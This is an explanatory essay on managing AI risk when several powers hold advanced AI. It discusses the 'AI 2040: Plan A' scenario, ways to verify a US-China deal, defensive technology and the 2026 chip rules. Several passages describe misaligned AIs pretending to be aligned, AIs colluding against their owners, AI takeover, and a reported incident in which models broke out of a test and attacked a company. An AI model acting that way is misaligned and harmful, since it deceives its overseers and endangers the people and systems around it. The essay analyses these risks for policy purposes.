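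In the model, this work lowers m but not o. With q at 0.7, it is worth as much as alignment research only if it cuts m by at least 1.4 times as much as alignment research cuts both risks. That could easily happen if very few people work on it, because the first researchers in a field tend to make the largest gains. Advocates of research on many AIs consider it neglected, which would explain why they disagree with Christiano about priorities even if they agreed with him about the dangers.

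One researcher who compared the two fields guessed that alignment was the better choice for additional technical work, other things being equal. But the researcher thought this choice usually mattered less than whether someone found the topic interesting.

Good figures on how safety funding is divided are hard to find. The Foresight Institute, which supports technologies for a decentralised AI world, offers $3 million to $5 million a year in grants for secure AI and brain research. One funder's grants are weak evidence about the whole field, but they show how small some budgets are. By comparison, the devices needed to verify one proposed American-Chinese agreement would cost billions.

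### What cooperative AI researchers try to build

*Cooperative AI* is research into how AIs with different owners and aims can reach agreements and keep them. AIs that represent people, companies or governments could make such agreements easier to reach by constantly looking for them and checking in advance whether each party is likely to keep its word.

Critch and others have studied simple programs that can read each other's code. Such a program can confirm that its counterpart will cooperate in return before it cooperates, whereas two people in the same position might both hold back because they can't read each other's minds. Powerful AIs that could inspect each other this way would have less reason to fight. But the methods would have to work on far more complicated AIs, and an AI would have to be sure that its rival was actually running the code it had inspected.

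Tools that help AIs cooperate could prevent a war between them, but they could also help the AIs conspire against their owners or make a deal that leaves humans out. Research on agreements that people can inspect and enforce therefore seems safer than research that only makes AIs better at agreeing with each other.

### Defensive technology

Advocates of defensive technology accept that many people will have powerful AI, so they try to make attacks harder. CFG, a European think tank, considers open-weight models useful for innovation and for preventing a concentration of power, but only alongside strong defences against misuse. Such defences matter more when powerful AI has more owners, because any one owner might cause a catastrophe.

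Some of these defences already exist. seL4, an operating system core, has been mathematically proven to keep programs separate. Each program can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one program gains as little as possible. In a DARPA test, autonomous vehicles running seL4 withstood attacks by professional hackers. Most software has no such proof, and rewriting the software that runs the world's hospitals, power grids and banks to this standard would be an enormous job.

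Cheaper measures could start sooner. Intelligence agencies, which collect undisclosed software flaws for their own use, could report them to the companies responsible and publish the details after a fixed period for repairs. Companies could also pay outsiders whose AIs find flaws. Biological defence is probably harder, because immune systems can't be updated like software, and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute even after an AI has designed it.

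### Safeguards that also stop a friendly AI

Defences such as secure networks and well-guarded laboratories make it harder for a misaligned AI to disable its rivals and seize power, but also harder for an aligned AI to disable misaligned rivals. Much safety work therefore makes a multipolar world more likely, and could raise the total risk if that world is dangerous enough.

Suppose a new defence cuts m by 0.05 but raises q from 0.7 to 0.8, because fewer leaders can overpower everyone else. With o fixed at 0.2, the effect depends on how dangerous a multipolar world was before the defence.

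| Original m | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 64% |

The same reasoning applies to racing. Someone who thinks a dominant AI would probably be bad has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close follower leaves the leader less time to take control. Trusting the leader, by contrast, is a reason not to compete with it. But a race also gives everyone an incentive to cut safety, so the increase in m may outweigh the benefit of a close contest.

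The paradox is weaker than it looks if defences also lower o. Before a takeover, people may not be able to tell whether the leading AI is aligned or only pretending to be, and an AI that is only pretending could break into the same networks as an aligned one. In the last row of the table, the total risk would stay at 62 per cent if the defence also cut o by 0.1.

People can also stop dangerous projects without relying on an AI to break into them. A government can order a company to shut down a data centre, and several governments can agree in advance on when they will give such an order. Governments can then have strong defences against attack without giving up the power to stop a misaligned AI.

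### AI 2040: a plan to slow down and keep several powers

The governments in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) take this approach. The scenario is a recommendation, which AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, explained the main options to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026. The last column of the table adds each option's likely effect on polarity.

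| Plan | What the United States does | Likely effect on the number of AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | Depends on how far ahead the winner gets |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China | Much the same as D |
| B | Also slows China down, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Fewer, unless it starts a war |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and develops AI gradually | More |
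| S | Shuts down development of more powerful AI, by agreement | No new ones while the ban holds |

Plan A is therefore an unusual kind of prevention. It prevents a race, and the loss of control that might follow, by letting dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarise his four principles: governments should buy time by avoiding an intelligence explosion, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. Publishing the research helps with the first three because inspectors can see whether anyone is breaking the rules, outside scientists can look for alignment problems, and companies that are behind can copy the leaders.

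The deal needs two kinds of data centre. One kind serves customers, whose conversations stay private. The connections between its chips are so slow that training a new model there would be very inefficient. In the other kind, developers train models and do research, and inspectors from several countries make sure they publish a record of all this work.

By the mid-2030s, the AIs match the best human experts in every field, and the two governments pause further advances for several years. The AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other companies' AIs watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

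*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why the governments must also limit economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. One country would then be able to crush the other, even though the deal had kept their AIs level. In the scenario, countries therefore limit their economies to one doubling a year.

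### Whether governments could verify the deal

Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could control the supply of new ones. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace others through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The price of inspection is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to Plan A.

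A government could still cheat with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. Kokotajlo guesses that a project with a tenth of the computing power does research about three times more slowly. By that rule, a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would take about seven years to do what all of them could do in one. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is more than a decade. Hidden chips would wear out and fall behind newer ones, but the secret project could use everything that honest researchers published. So the safe length of a pause depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

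The deal might also collapse openly. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but that Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo estimates that if computing power had grown a hundredfold by the time Plan A collapsed, the new race would go about ten times as fast as the one the deal had stopped.

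The scenario's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which either government can trigger switches that destroy the new data centres and return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. In case the switches fail, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then easily seize the other's data centres, though the owner would probably destroy the chips first. He hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres in either country.

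The published research would still be known even if chips were destroyed. If the deal collapsed, many more companies would know how to build advanced AI than before it, so a new race could have more competitors. Some critics add that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Defenders reply that companies would search less eagerly for discoveries they had to share, and that regulators could make larger training runs the main source of progress. The critics answer that many past breakthroughs, including the Transformer, came from researchers who published freely.

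One proposed alternative is to dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them. That would make inspection easier, since inspectors would only have to look for new factories. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a greater advantage in a world where nobody else had any. A long shutdown would also give the project many years to improve its methods.

### Whether governments would agree to it

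The political obstacles look larger than the technical ones. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A needs China and the United States each to have the strengths of both, and assumes that they do. China can direct companies and build quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions but much less power to command its companies.

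China would have some reason to accept a deal. It is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and its leaders also have cause to fear losing control of AI. The United States, which leads, would give up more. But Kokotajlo thinks AI is more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are, and a superintelligence could help an American president or chief executive seize power at home. Many Americans would therefore benefit from a deal even if their country lost its lead.

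The scenario's writers put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Lawfare's interviewer said they had recently raised their estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered their estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. They made these changes after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly supported the petition.

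Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He also takes seriously a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who fears that constant talk of a race with China strengthens the belief that somebody can win it.

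Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead. In the model, total risk is 62 per cent when m is 0.8, which roughly fits his view that AIs would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. Plan A would then cut the risk by 47 points. A campaign that made the deal one percentage point more likely would cut the risk by 0.47 points, compared with 0.7 for management in the first table. To match management, the campaign would have to make the deal 1.5 points more likely, or almost 6 points if m were only 0.3.

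### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk, but about much less than Plan A covers. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on an incident channel, and their next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel is a tool for managing a world of several advanced AIs. If an American AI escaped and attacked a Chinese network, for example, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident before China retaliated.

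Presidents Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

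These promises require almost none of the measures in Plan A. Neither side has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, count its chips or read its research. The talks have not yet changed how fast anyone may develop AI, but they do show that both leaders are willing to discuss superintelligence as a shared danger, which makes a later deal somewhat easier to imagine.

### The chip rules of November 2026

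The American restriction on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for the restriction, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing export controls (BIS 2026).

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between data centres that they run as one. Those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

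The rule also extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. At the same time, the government formally cancelled a January 2025 export classification for AI model weights. It had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing that classification.

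This rule aims to prevent a multipolar world by keeping followers behind. It belongs with Plan B, since it slows China without China's consent. If it works, Chinese developers will take longer to match each American advance, and fewer countries will have the most powerful AIs. But at least three American companies share the frontier, and the rule doesn't widen the gaps between them. It might replace a contest between the two countries with one among American companies, which would still be a multipolar world unless one company pulled ahead or the government took control of them all.

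Export controls have an uncertain effect on a future deal with China. Tighter controls could make China keener on an agreement that lets it catch up, and licensing gives officials records of where large numbers of chips are, which inspectors would need. But the controls give China a stronger reason to make its own chips in factories that no foreign inspector can enter. Rodriguez and Cox list both enforcing and repealing export controls among the steps that Kokotajlo's team would consider. The team also suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring AI companies to use perhaps 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave about 20 per cent for research. A government could take these three steps at home without waiting for China, and they would lower the risk whether one AI came to dominate or several did.
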